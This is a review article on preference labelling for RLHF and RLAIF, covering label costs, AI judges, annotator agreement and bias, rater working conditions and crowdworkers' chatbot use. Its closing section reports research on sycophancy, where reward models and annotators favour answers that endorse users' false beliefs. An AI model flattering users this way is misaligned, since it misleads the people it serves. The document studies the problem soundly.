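# Annotator bias and manipulation in reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback

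## What labels cost and why developers use AI judges

Developers first train a language model to predict text (pretraining), and usually then on written examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). To improve its answers further, they collect preference labels, which record which of two answers to the same prompt an annotator judged better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people supply the labels. A reward model learns from them to score any answer, and the developer trains the language model towards answers that score highly. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) follows the same procedure with labels from an AI judge, a language model that compares or scores answers. Accidental or deliberate distortions in the labels can therefore change how the trained model behaves.

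A developer pays for the labels and for computing. Replacing human annotators with an AI judge cuts the cost of the labels by a factor of a hundred or more but leaves most of the computing cost unchanged.

### Prices per label

According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a single human preference label costs about $1 or more as of 2026, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a label from an AI model costs less than $0.01. At these prices, 100,000 comparisons would cost $100,000 to $1 million with human labels and under $1,000 with AI labels. The $1 million figure is a rough upper estimate, because the $10 price is per prompt and one prompt can include several comparisons. The AI figure is also rough, because Lambert's example of a judge is GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and a newer model that writes out long reasoning before each verdict may well cost more.

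Developers also have to pay for human labels repeatedly. Preference labels work best on answers from the model being trained or a closely related one, so teams collect new labels as the model changes. Lambert estimates that getting the most out of human data costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

The best-known earlier estimate showed a much narrower gap. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, put a human label at $0.67 and an AI label at $0.06, using list prices from September 2023. Google Cloud's annotation service then charged $90 to $129 per 1,000 units of 50 words, or about $0.11 per 50 words at the midpoint. A Reddit post with two candidate summaries averaged 304 words, and 304 / 50 × $0.11 = $0.67. For the AI side they took GPT-4's price of $0.03 per 1,000 tokens (word fragments) read and $0.06 per 1,000 written. The prompt averaged 830 tokens and the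 judge's reasoning 61, and they counted each comparison twice, with the answers in swapped order, because judges tend to favour one position:

2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) / 1,000 = $0.057

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators, the higher price of experts and the work of setting up the AI labelling. The estimate is also based on the price of a judge they did not use. The labels in their main experiments came from Google's PaLM 2 Large.

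*HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a study by a team at Tencent, compares the cost of human and AI labels. Three human annotators together cost ¥6.3 per pair of answers. Each prompt had nine answers, which makes 36 pairs, and the paper puts the human cost per prompt at "approximately ¥150". But 36 × ¥6.3 is ¥226.8, and the paper does not explain the difference. The difference hardly affects the comparison with GPT-3.5, which labelled a prompt for ¥0.32. Human labels cost about 470 times as much by the lower figure and about 710 times as much by the higher one.

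Short items are cheap to label, whether humans or AI models do the work. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid $0.083 per human label and $0.001 per GPT-5.2 label to classify single TikTok comments as hostile to immigrants or not. This task takes far less reading than comparing two long answers.

| Prices from | Item labelled | 100,000 human labels | 100,000 AI labels |
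|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert | pair of answers, 2026 | $100,000 to $1 million | under $1,000 |
| Lee and colleagues | pair of summaries, 2023 | $67,000 | about $5,700 |
| Li and colleagues | pair of answers, 2024 | ¥630,000 (three annotators per pair) | about ¥890 |
| Hakimi and colleagues | one short comment, 2026 | $8,300 | about $110 |

### Computing costs

The model has to generate the answers before anyone can compare them, and that costs the same whoever does the comparing. The larger expense comes afterwards. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this work, four models run together:

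- The policy, which is the model in training, writes an answer.
- The reward model, which the developer has already trained on the preference labels, scores it.
- A frozen reference copy of the starting model computes how probable that answer was before training, so that the algorithm can penalise drift.
- The value model predicts the score, and the algorithm updates the policy according to how far the real score departs from the prediction.

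If each of the four models has 13 billion parameters at two bytes each, their weights take up 104 GB, not counting the working memory needed to update two of them. Li and colleagues report that, after some engineering, PPO with a policy and reward model of that size needed at least eight 40 GB GPUs, and a training step took 125 seconds instead of 166.

In its ordinary form, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) saves wages, vendors' fees and waiting time, but adds the cost of running the judge. Lee and colleagues argue that even a very large judge need not be prohibitively expensive, because it labels the dataset once and takes no part in the reinforcement learning.

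Lee and colleagues also tried a direct version, in which the judge scores every answer during training. This removes the need to label pairs and train a reward model, but the judge has to run throughout training. By a rough count from their settings, labelling 92,000 pairs twice takes about 184,000 calls to the judge, while scoring one answer to each of some 117,000 training posts over eight passes takes about 935,000. They used the smallest PaLM 2 as the judge for this version to hold the cost down. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the labels themselves, so it needs neither a reward model nor a value model, which saves more computing than any choice of annotator.

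Lambert quotes figures for Olmo 3, an open model with 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. Each run of the DPO stage took about 18 hours on 64 GPUs. A later reinforcement learning run took 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that is roughly $226,000, more than twice the price of 100,000 human labels at $1 each. This run rewarded checkable answers, not preferences, so it is only a guide to the size of such runs. Lambert estimates that developing a training recipe can take 10 to 100 times as much computing as the final runs. A team testing many variants can afford new AI labels for each one, but human labels at $1 each would be too expensive.

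### What the cheaper labels bought

Lee and colleagues compared human and AI labels on Reddit post summaries, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. They took existing datasets of human comparisons, had PaLM 2 Large label the same pairs again, and trained one reward model on each set of labels. They then used each reward model to train a separate copy of the same small PaLM 2 model. Three human raters ranked the results for each item.

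On summaries, evaluators preferred the AI-trained policy to the starting model 71% of the time and the human-trained policy 73% of the time. On helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. When evaluators compared the two trained policies directly, they preferred the AI-trained one 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue, and neither result was distinguishable from an even split. On the third task, they rated 88% of the AI-trained policy's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the human-trained policy and 64% for the starting model.

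Part of the gain over the starting model came from length. Both trained policies wrote longer summaries, and when Lee and colleagues corrected for this statistically, the win rates fell from 71% and 73% to 59% and 61%. More than half of the margin above 50% was therefore associated with length, under both human and AI labels. The two policies remained nearly equal after the correction, but this result comes from short texts whose quality a reader can judge quickly, and it may not extend to answers that require checking.

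Li and colleagues sampled 500 pairs per category and had human evaluators check GPT-3.5's labels. The labels were right 78% of the time on open questions, 56% on mathematics, and 48% on multiple-choice questions, which is slightly worse than chance. GPT-3.5 tended to give higher scores to detailed, well-presented answers even when they were incorrect.

Evaluators preferred the policy trained on these labels to the starting model (a 58% win ratio), but the share of answers that met the basic requirements of the prompt fell from 62.9% to 58.3%. The policy's average over four standard benchmarks also dropped, from 47.3 to 39.4 after 360 training steps.

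Their remedy, hybrid labelling, gives the judge the standard answer to each problem. The judge first marks each response correct or incorrect by its final answer, and ranks every correct response above every incorrect one. It then compares the reasoning of the correct responses, but does not rank the incorrect ones against each other. Overall accuracy rose from 58.6% to 68.4%, reaching 80% on mathematics and 82% on multiple choice.

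The extra cost was ¥0.03 per prompt, excluding the standard answers, which someone has to write if the dataset lacks them. After training on the hybrid labels, the benchmark average held at 47.3 and the satisfaction rate reached 65.0%. The benchmark result is the stronger evidence because the human evaluation covered only 240 prompts, and the satisfaction rates amount to 11 fewer acceptable answers under basic labelling and 5 more under hybrid labelling. Li and colleagues trained no policy on human labels, so their experiment shows that better AI labels help, but not how human labels would have done.

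PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 are long obsolete, so those accuracy rates don't describe current judges. But newer models still do worse than humans on some tasks. In *MM-RLHF* (2025), a project on models that handle images as well as text, GPT-4o was significantly worse than human experts at comparing responses, so the team paid for human labels. In Hakimi and colleagues' classification task, however, classifiers trained on about 25,000 GPT-5.2 labels, which cost $28, outperformed classifiers trained on 3,800 human labels, which cost $316. The advantage depended on asking GPT-5.2 the same two narrow questions that the human annotators answered. The study also kept humans as the standard for evaluation, and its labels had a definition, which makes them an easier case than preference.

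### Dividing the labels between humans and AI

Lee and colleagues found no benefit from simply combining human and AI labels. A policy trained on both beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a policy trained on human labels alone, a difference that could be due to chance. In more recent work, researchers spend the human labeling budget on selected pairs of responses.

The most detailed of these designs is *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025). An AI model labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels. For each pair, the method then takes the reward model's score for the answer labelled better and subtracts its score for the other. A large positive difference means the label fits the pattern of the rest, so the method keeps it. A small or negative difference means the label is suspect. The method assumes that the labels with the most negative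 differences are wrong and flips them automatically. It sends pairs with differences just above those to human annotators, then trains a new reward model on the corrected labels and repeats the process.

On two public datasets, Xu and colleagues report matching the accuracy of full human labelling with 6–7% of the human labels. DPO on the resulting data also produced better models than DPO on the fully human-labelled data. At Lambert's lower price, 100,000 comparisons would then cost $7,000 to $8,000 instead of $100,000. The pairs that reach humans are the hard ones, so the saving would be smaller if they cost more than average to label.

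The selection rule can miss mistakes that the judge makes consistently, because the reward model will learn them too and the affected pairs will show large positive differences. Those pairs then count as trustworthy and aren't sent to humans for review. Xu and colleagues guard against gross failure by having users check a sample from the trusted region, but the sample is under 0.1% of the data, or fewer than 100 pairs in 100,000. That would probably reveal a judge that had misunderstood the task, but it could easily miss one that leans a few points towards longer answers.

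Other designs choose the pairs differently. HyPER, by Miranda and colleagues (2025), predicts how well a reward model would perform if trained on each possible mixture of human and AI labels, then picks the best mixture. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) points out that HyPER's experiments covered reward models and best-of-N selection (drawing several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one) but did not test whether the benefit carries over to a trained policy. That paper trains a policy with DPO on a mixture of human labels for selected comparisons and AI probabilities for the rest.

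*HyPAC* (2026) presents a method for labelling in general that routes each item to a cheap model, a slower reasoning model or a human. It aims to minimise cost, with a formal guarantee that the error rate stays under a chosen limit. The guarantee assumes that the human label is correct. That assumption is doubtful for preferences because, as *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) emphasises, annotators may legitimately prefer different answers and there is typically no true label.

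Human effort can also go into the judge's instructions. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which trained reward models on data curated jointly by humans and AI models, found that AI labels improved when the judge received a written specification of what the preference was about. Without such specifications, the training set contained pairs with opposite preferences, and the reward models tended to rely on superficial features such as text format.

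### The market for human labels

Human labelling is still a large business despite cheap AI labels. Surge AI, a San Francisco company whose customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024, and Reuters reported in July 2025 that it had contracted with more than a million labellers. It now emphasises specialised fields such as medicine and law. Its revenue also covers written demonstrations, evaluation data and training environments, so its customers spent at most that amount on preference labels from Surge, and perhaps much less.

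Ordinary labelling work pays modestly. Hakimi and colleagues, for example, paid £9 an hour through Prolific, a platform for online studies. Good vendors are harder to find. Lambert writes that they are short of capacity at the peak of demand and that access depends partly on whom the buyer knows. Lambert also reports that much of the industry regards human data as a major technical advantage. NVIDIA has trained models on a mix of human preferences from the labelling firm Scale AI and AI feedback. The mix that leading developers use today is not public. Lambert advises newcomers to start with AI feedback and expect to add human labels as the operation grows.

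Lambert's reason is the rule of thumb that human labels are noisy with little bias, while AI labels have little noise and more bias. Price records cannot be used to test it. A developer can reduce the effect of noise by buying more labels, because random errors average out, but a bias the labels share remains. Suppose a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. With 100 labels, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, and the lean towards length is hard to tell from chance. With 100,000, it is about 0.15 points, and a reward model can learn the lean almost exactly.

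Hakimi and colleagues' data show how easily a change of prompt can cause such a shift. GPT-5.2 classed 5,651 of 25,974 comments as anti-immigrant when asked the two narrow questions and 7,847 when asked one broad question, a net increase of 2,196.

Even a buyer who pays $10 for a judgement has no simple way to find out how carefully the annotator made it. *How Humans Help LLMs* treats the finished model's performance as a noisy proxy for any one annotator's effort, because performance is known late, reflects all the annotators at once and depends on many things besides their work.

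## Studies of the annotators themselves

A buyer cannot see how carefully an annotator worked, so the usual check is to give two people the same pair of answers and count how often they choose the same answer. Less often, researchers give one person the same pair twice. Neither check can show that a label is right, and the results of both depend heavily on the task.

### Agreement between annotators

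The early papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) reported poor to fair agreement. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), workers from Scale AI picked the best of four texts, so random choices would match 25% of the time. The researchers' choices matched the workers' 38% of the time on a sentiment task and 46% on summaries. The task was hard enough that the researchers matched one another only about 60% of the time, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

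In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), annotators compared summaries in pairs, so random choices would match 50% of the time. On one subset, they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another (73%). Agreement between researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest, and reached about 95% when they discussed the comparisons first. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reported 72.6% agreement among the annotators for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences. Anthropic did not filter its crowdworkers by agreement, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) reported that they agreed with the company's researchers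 only about 63% of the time.

Later studies found similar rates of agreement, although the answers have become longer and the annotators more specialised. Student annotators for *RMB* (2024), a test of reward models, agreed on 70% of helpfulness comparisons and 86% of harmlessness comparisons. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts labelled each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Two experts chose the same report 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.428.

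A model trained on these labels could match about 86% of them, more than the 71.4% that the paper treats as a practical upper bound on accuracy. It would reach 86% by always picking the majority's choice, which matches all three experts on the unanimous pairs and two of the three on the rest.

Some studies report agreement far outside this range. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people who scored the same answers had a mean pairwise correlation of 0.967. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), people choosing between open-ended research proposals had a Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, of only 0.238. An agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how different the answers were.

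### Why agreement can hide a shared bias

If every pair had a right answer and annotators made independent errors at the same rate, an agreement rate of 72% would mean that each annotator was right about 83% of the time (0.83² + 0.17² ≈ 0.72). The majority label of three such annotators would be right 92% of the time, and would match a researcher who was also right 83% of the time on 78% of pairs. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. This is very close to the predicted 78%, so a good part of the disagreement in their data behaved like random error.

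Annotators and researchers who shared a bias could produce the same numbers. Suppose each annotator picks the longer of two equally good answers 90% of the time. Two annotators then agree on 82% of those pairs (0.9² + 0.1²), compared with 50% if length had no influence. Because the bias raises agreement, a developer who dismisses annotators for disagreeing with their colleagues would dismiss the ones who resist it.

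### Agreement with oneself

Having annotators judge the same items twice tests whether their views are stable. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared two answers to each of their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal memories and one without. Ten returned after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%).

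That is a low figure for people judging answers to their own questions, but some of the changes were mild, since a move to "about the same" also counted as a failure to repeat. With 75 comparisons, the true rate could plausibly lie between 57% and 79%. Participants repeated 73.9% of their strong preferences and 58.6% of their slight ones. The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few comparisons it could be due to chance.

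In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the overall similarity of two answers on a five-point scale. They gave the same score in 16 of 24 repeats, and the average change was a third of a point. Rating similarity may be easier than judging which answer is better.

If one person reproduces a preference about 70% of the time, two people who agree 72% of the time may have the same tastes and disagree because each is inconsistent. This is only a possibility, since the two rates come from different tasks, and few preference datasets have the same person judge the same comparison twice, which would settle the question.

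### Labels without preferences

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some labels record no preference. They draw on survey research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave essentially random answers when researchers asked them the same political question months apart. Ghafouri and colleagues place labels on a range from no signal to strong signal and distinguish four types:

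- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to give one.
- A constructed preference is one that the annotator forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so a change of wording can reverse it.
- A measurement artefact comes from a failure in the task, such as a misread answer or a misunderstood scale.
- A genuine preference is a real attitude, usually stable over time and across equivalent wordings, though it may be only weakly formed.

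They accept that annotators probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They are concerned about value judgements, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral.

Ghafouri and colleagues used two datasets. The first was PRISM, by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in which 1,500 people from 75 countries held conversations with 21 language models and scored the answers. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where the same person gave identical answers, from the same model to the same prompt, scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

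Because the researchers selected these cases for inconsistency, the proportions cannot show how common non-attitudes are. The classification also depended on the content. The researchers assumed that nobody could have a stable preference about a greeting, so they classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and thanks as non-attitudes. But PRISM participants saw several models' answers together at the start of a conversation, and a plain greeting may deserve a different score beside a better or worse one.

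The paper also gives two overall rates of conflict in PRISM at the same similarity threshold and does not reconcile them. The main table has 136 conflicting pairs out of 683 (19.9%), while an appendix has 24,138 out of 43,933 (54.9%). The larger count may include pairs of different models' answers to one prompt, which a careful annotator should often score differently.

For the second dataset, *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people in the United States rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100 (as harmful as possible). No prompt appears twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used seven pairs of similar prompts. They judged the two prompts in three of the pairs to be equivalent in meaning, and in 16.7% of cases an annotator's ratings of the two differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls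 and 0 to a reworded version of it. In each of the other four pairs, the researchers judged one prompt to be worse, and in 7.9% of cases an annotator rated the worse prompt at least 16 points less harmful than the milder one.

These are the paper's best evidence that wording affects judgements, although they rest on seven pairs and one researcher's view of which prompts were equivalent. The paper's broader figure for *PluriHarms*, 240 conflicts in 673 comparisons (35.7%), is less useful because, by the definitions in the paper's appendix, 106 of the 240 are cases where the annotator gave a higher rating to the prompt that the researchers considered worse.

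### What filtering removes

According to the abstract, filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts the mean rating by more than 13 points, but neither number quite matches the paper's analysis.

Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or child harm. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same size drawn from that annotator's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that the annotator's ratings vary as much within the theme as they do overall, and a low ratio means that they are more alike within the theme. The researchers treated a high ratio as a sign of inconsistency and split the annotators at the median ratio.

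The consistent half rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful, on average, than the inconsistent half. If the halves are equal in size, filtering out either one moves the overall mean by half that gap, about 6.6 points.

To get majority labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Compared with draws from everyone, the label flipped for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they drew only from the consistent half of the annotators, and for 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half. The paper doesn't show how it got its headline figure of 18.6%, but it probably added the two counts, which together make 18.7% of 150. The analysis also doesn't test the effect of removing a random half of the annotators, which would probably flip some labels too, because *PluriHarms* deliberately includes many borderline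 prompts.

A larger problem is that the ratio may not measure noise. The prompts in *PluriHarms* run from harmless to dangerous by design, often on the same theme. Suppose one annotator rates every prompt about privacy 30 and every prompt about child harm 90, whatever it asks for. That annotator's ratio is 0, which counts as perfectly consistent. A second annotator rates the harmless prompts 10 and the dangerous ones 90 on both themes, and gets a ratio close to 1. Filtering would keep the first annotator and drop the second, who read the prompts more carefully.

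This could also explain why annotators with high ratios gave lower harm ratings (a correlation of −0.65). People who judge each request separately will rate innocent questions about an alarming topic lower than people who react to the topic itself. Carelessness could also produce a gap, since random ratings average near 50. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to repeat identical prompts and check whether the annotators with high ratios contradict themselves.

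Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and similar traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio. The filter therefore does not appear to remove one demographic group, but it could still remove people from every group who share a moral outlook. Filtering changed the result, but their data do not establish whether it removes noise or people with more permissive views. They call it an open question whether filtering improves the reward model.

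### Nationality, politics, gender and expertise

PRISM has the widest range of nationalities of the datasets here, and Kirk and colleagues used it to argue that developers should think carefully about whose feedback they collect. But participants wrote their own prompts, so a difference in scores between two countries can reflect what people asked as well as how they judged the answers. PluriHarms avoids this problem because everyone rated the same prompts, though it covers only one country.

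In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues treat disagreement between annotators as a sign of differing values. Harm ratings were higher among annotators who had experienced more online toxicity or used social media more often, and lower among those who were male, liberal or more educated. The researchers' model did not select race, income, sexual orientation or the importance of religion as predictors on their own, though some of these traits slightly changed how much weight annotators gave to particular harms.

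Demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when the model included interactions between them. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved child harm or crime, explained 27.3% in a separate model. Most of the variation has to come from the prompts because they range so widely in harm. Even so, the traits are poor predictors of any one person's label. They matter more in aggregate, because a group that rates everything a few points lower can change the majority label on a borderline prompt.

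Annotators are not a representative sample of any population. Of the 21 who answered Stiennon and colleagues' survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino, and 62% were women.

Even the experts who compared research reports often disagreed, though less on law (kappa 0.503) than on the arts (0.348). Lack of expertise may make annotators more sensitive to wording. In Ghafouri and colleagues' study of three pairs of equivalent prompts, 24.2% of annotators rated the two reactor prompts more than 30 points apart, and 22.2% did so for the prompts about finding software flaws. Only 5.0% did so for the prompts about Goldman Sachs executives, but nearly everyone considered those prompts harmless, which left less room for their ratings to differ.

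### Different readings of the same word

Two annotators can also disagree because they interpret the instructions differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each annotator can apply their own reading consistently, so showing them the same item twice will not reveal the difference. Developers should address this kind of disagreement by rewriting the instructions, whereas if annotators have different values, developers might train separate models for them or represent both views.

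Developers have sometimes deliberately let annotators interpret the criteria for themselves. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes between using annotators to extend the developer's own judgement and using them as independent evidence about what is good. It places Bai and colleagues in the second group, because they let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit" and hoped that a varied crowd would make up for less checking. On that approach, a low agreement rate with Anthropic's researchers is not necessarily a fault. But the labels then mix differences in values with differences in interpretation, and analysing the choices alone cannot fully separate the two. Researchers would have to ask annotators how they understood the criterion, or test whether particular items work differently for different groups.

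### Working conditions and the rater-state hypothesis

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that working conditions can push many annotators' labels in the same direction. Annotators who spend long periods under stress, or reading about abuse and self-harm, might come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If hundreds of them work for the same vendor under the same rules, the shift would not average out, and checks of agreement between annotators would not detect it.

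They illustrate this with a simple model. Let *f* be the fraction of labels made under strain and *d* the amount by which strain raises the probability of choosing the comforting answer. The average probability then rises by *f* × *d*. If strain affects 20% of labels and raises the probability by 15 percentage points, the average rises by 3 percentage points.

Shared conditions also reduce how much information a given number of labels provides. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard survey formula that divides the sample size by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* for clusters of *n* people with a correlation of *r*. For clusters of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so 1,000 annotators give about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation makes the average shift harder to measure but does not change its size.

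All of these values are illustrative. Nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF annotators, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present no evidence that strain has changed a preference label. Content moderators and safety labellers have worked under serious, documented psychological strain, with high volumes, disturbing material and little support. Some of them may also do preference work, and preference work may itself include distressing prompts, but the public record does not show how often either happens.

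Anyone with the right logs could test the hypothesis. If it is correct, an annotator's preference for validating answers should grow with exposure to distressing material. The hypothesis loses support if that growth disappears after accounting for the topic, the model version and changes to the rubric (the written criteria). Outsiders can examine only the finished models, where a warm tone on sensitive topics could just as easily come from deliberate design.

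Stiennon and colleagues ran a simple version of the drift test. Throughout the project, they had annotators compare human-written summaries with those of one baseline model, and checked whether the annotators' preference changed. It stayed roughly constant, though the task was summarising Reddit posts, not replying to people in crisis.

Workers themselves describe more ordinary pressures. For *Google's AI Chatbot Is Trained by Humans Who Say They're Overworked, Underpaid and Frustrated* (2023), Bloomberg interviewed six contract workers and obtained internal documents, which contained convoluted instructions and time limits as short as three minutes for checking an answer. The workers spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. In 2025, people who rated Google's AI answers through the contractor GlobalLogic told the Guardian about shrinking time limits and rolling layoffs.

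Journalists hear from workers willing to talk, so these accounts cannot show how common the conditions are, although documents support some of the details. None of the reporting connects the conditions to particular labels. A worker with three minutes to judge a long technical answer will probably rely on length, layout and confident tone, but that is an inference, and testing it would require randomly assigning time limits.

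### Annotators who use chatbots

A rushed worker can also paste the task into a chatbot. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to summarise abstracts of medical papers. Using keystroke records and a classifier for machine-written text, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The sample was only a few dozen people. In a follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), Veselovsky and colleagues estimated the share at around 30%. Asking workers not to use a model and making it harder, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut use by about half.

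Neither estimate measures how many preference labels come from chatbots today. Writing a summary takes much longer than clicking on the better of two answers, so the workers in these studies were more tempted to use a chatbot. But comparing two long technical answers can take longer than writing a short summary, and chatbots have become far better and more widely available since 2023.

Chatbot use is also harder to detect in preference labels than in summaries, because a comparison produces only a choice and a completion time, with no text to examine. Annotators who rely on the same chatbot could even score better on the usual quality checks, since they will tend to agree with one another and to repeat their earlier choices. The developer would then pay human annotation rates for labels with an AI judge's biases.

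### What screening, repeats and clearer rubrics improve

Screening annotators has less evidence behind it than its wide use suggests. Ouyang and colleagues selected annotators by testing their sensitivity to different groups' preferences and their ability to spot harmful content. The selected annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a separate group from the same vendors who had not taken the test. The test was not meant to raise agreement, but the result gives no reason to think that screened annotators are more consistent.

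Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering their data generally made the reward model less accurate. Leaving out annotators with poor agreement did not help, and low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still worth including. These results are a reason for caution about filtering by consistency, although the study's task involved fewer conflicts of values than harm ratings do.

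Training and feedback look more promising. Stiennon and colleagues gave annotators practice comparisons with explanations, answered their questions in a shared chat room and reviewed disagreements. Chance-corrected agreement between annotators and researchers on summaries was about 0.28 in the 2019 study and 0.54 in theirs. The two studies also differed in the number of options and the quality of the summaries, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to training.

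Repeating items measures annotators' unreliability but does not reduce it. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. They estimate that 5% repetition adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. This much repetition is enough to estimate the consistency of a whole dataset, but too little to judge individual annotators. An annotator who makes the same choice 70% of the time in the long run could easily score between 50% and 90% on 20 repeats.

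Researchers can use items with an obvious answer to check whether annotators are paying attention. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, annotators gave the maximum similarity score in 46 of 48 judgements of identical answers, which shows that they were. However, an attentive annotator can still be unsure which of two good answers is better.

Asking narrower questions produces the clearest gain in agreement. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave one overall preference agreed 61.65% of the time. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Splitting the question removes one source of disagreement, because annotators no longer have to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety. The developer decides that instead when combining the two scores.

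## Patterns found in existing preference data

The labels in a finished preference dataset may reveal a bias that annotators share, even though agreement rates cannot. Researchers can measure how the two answers in each pair differ and estimate which differences predict the preferred answer.

### How the analysis works

The usual tool is logistic regression. For each pair, the researcher records whether answer A shows more of a feature than answer B (+1), less (−1) or about the same (0). The regression gives each feature a weight and predicts the winner from the weighted sum:

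P(A preferred to B) = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ)

The x's are the recorded differences, the w's are the weights, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns the sum into a probability. This is a form of the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability depends only on the difference between two answers' scores. If two answers are equal in every other feature the researcher measured, an answer that has a feature with a weight of 0.24 has a 56% chance of being preferred over one that lacks it. With a weight of 0, the chance is 50%.

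A related method tests the reward model instead of the labels. The researcher rewrites an answer to change one feature and compares the reward model's scores for the two versions. Any difference in score must come from the rewrite, but a rewrite often changes more than the intended feature.

### Agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used regression to look for sycophancy, the endorsement of a user's belief even when it is false. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset labelled by crowdworkers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on features that included truthfulness, politeness, humour, assertiveness, and agreement with beliefs the user had stated or implied. The regression model predicted 71.3% of held-out labels, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter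 reward model trained on the same data (about 72%).

No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors, though assertiveness was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also raised the chance of being preferred, so an answer that endorses a user's mistake gains from agreeing but loses from being untrue. Sharma and colleagues did not ask GPT-4 whether the user was right, so the measured effect of agreement combines flattery with justified agreement. The features also did not include answer length.

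In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and used the reward model behind Claude 2, Anthropic's assistant at the time, to score answers to users who held them. For each misconception, the researchers drew 4,096 sycophantic answers and kept the one that a related reward model scored highest, so the sycophantic answers were strong competitors.

The reward model scored sycophantic answers above short corrections 95% of the time, but it may have been rewarding detail, because the short corrections gave no explanation. Corrections that explained the mistake usually won, although the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The 45% figure is better evidence of a problem, but it probably rests on only a few dozen misconceptions, since the researchers split the 266 into eight levels of difficulty.

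Crowdworkers also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up, so the result shows that persuasive falsehoods can fool annotators, but not that annotators like to hear their own views repeated.

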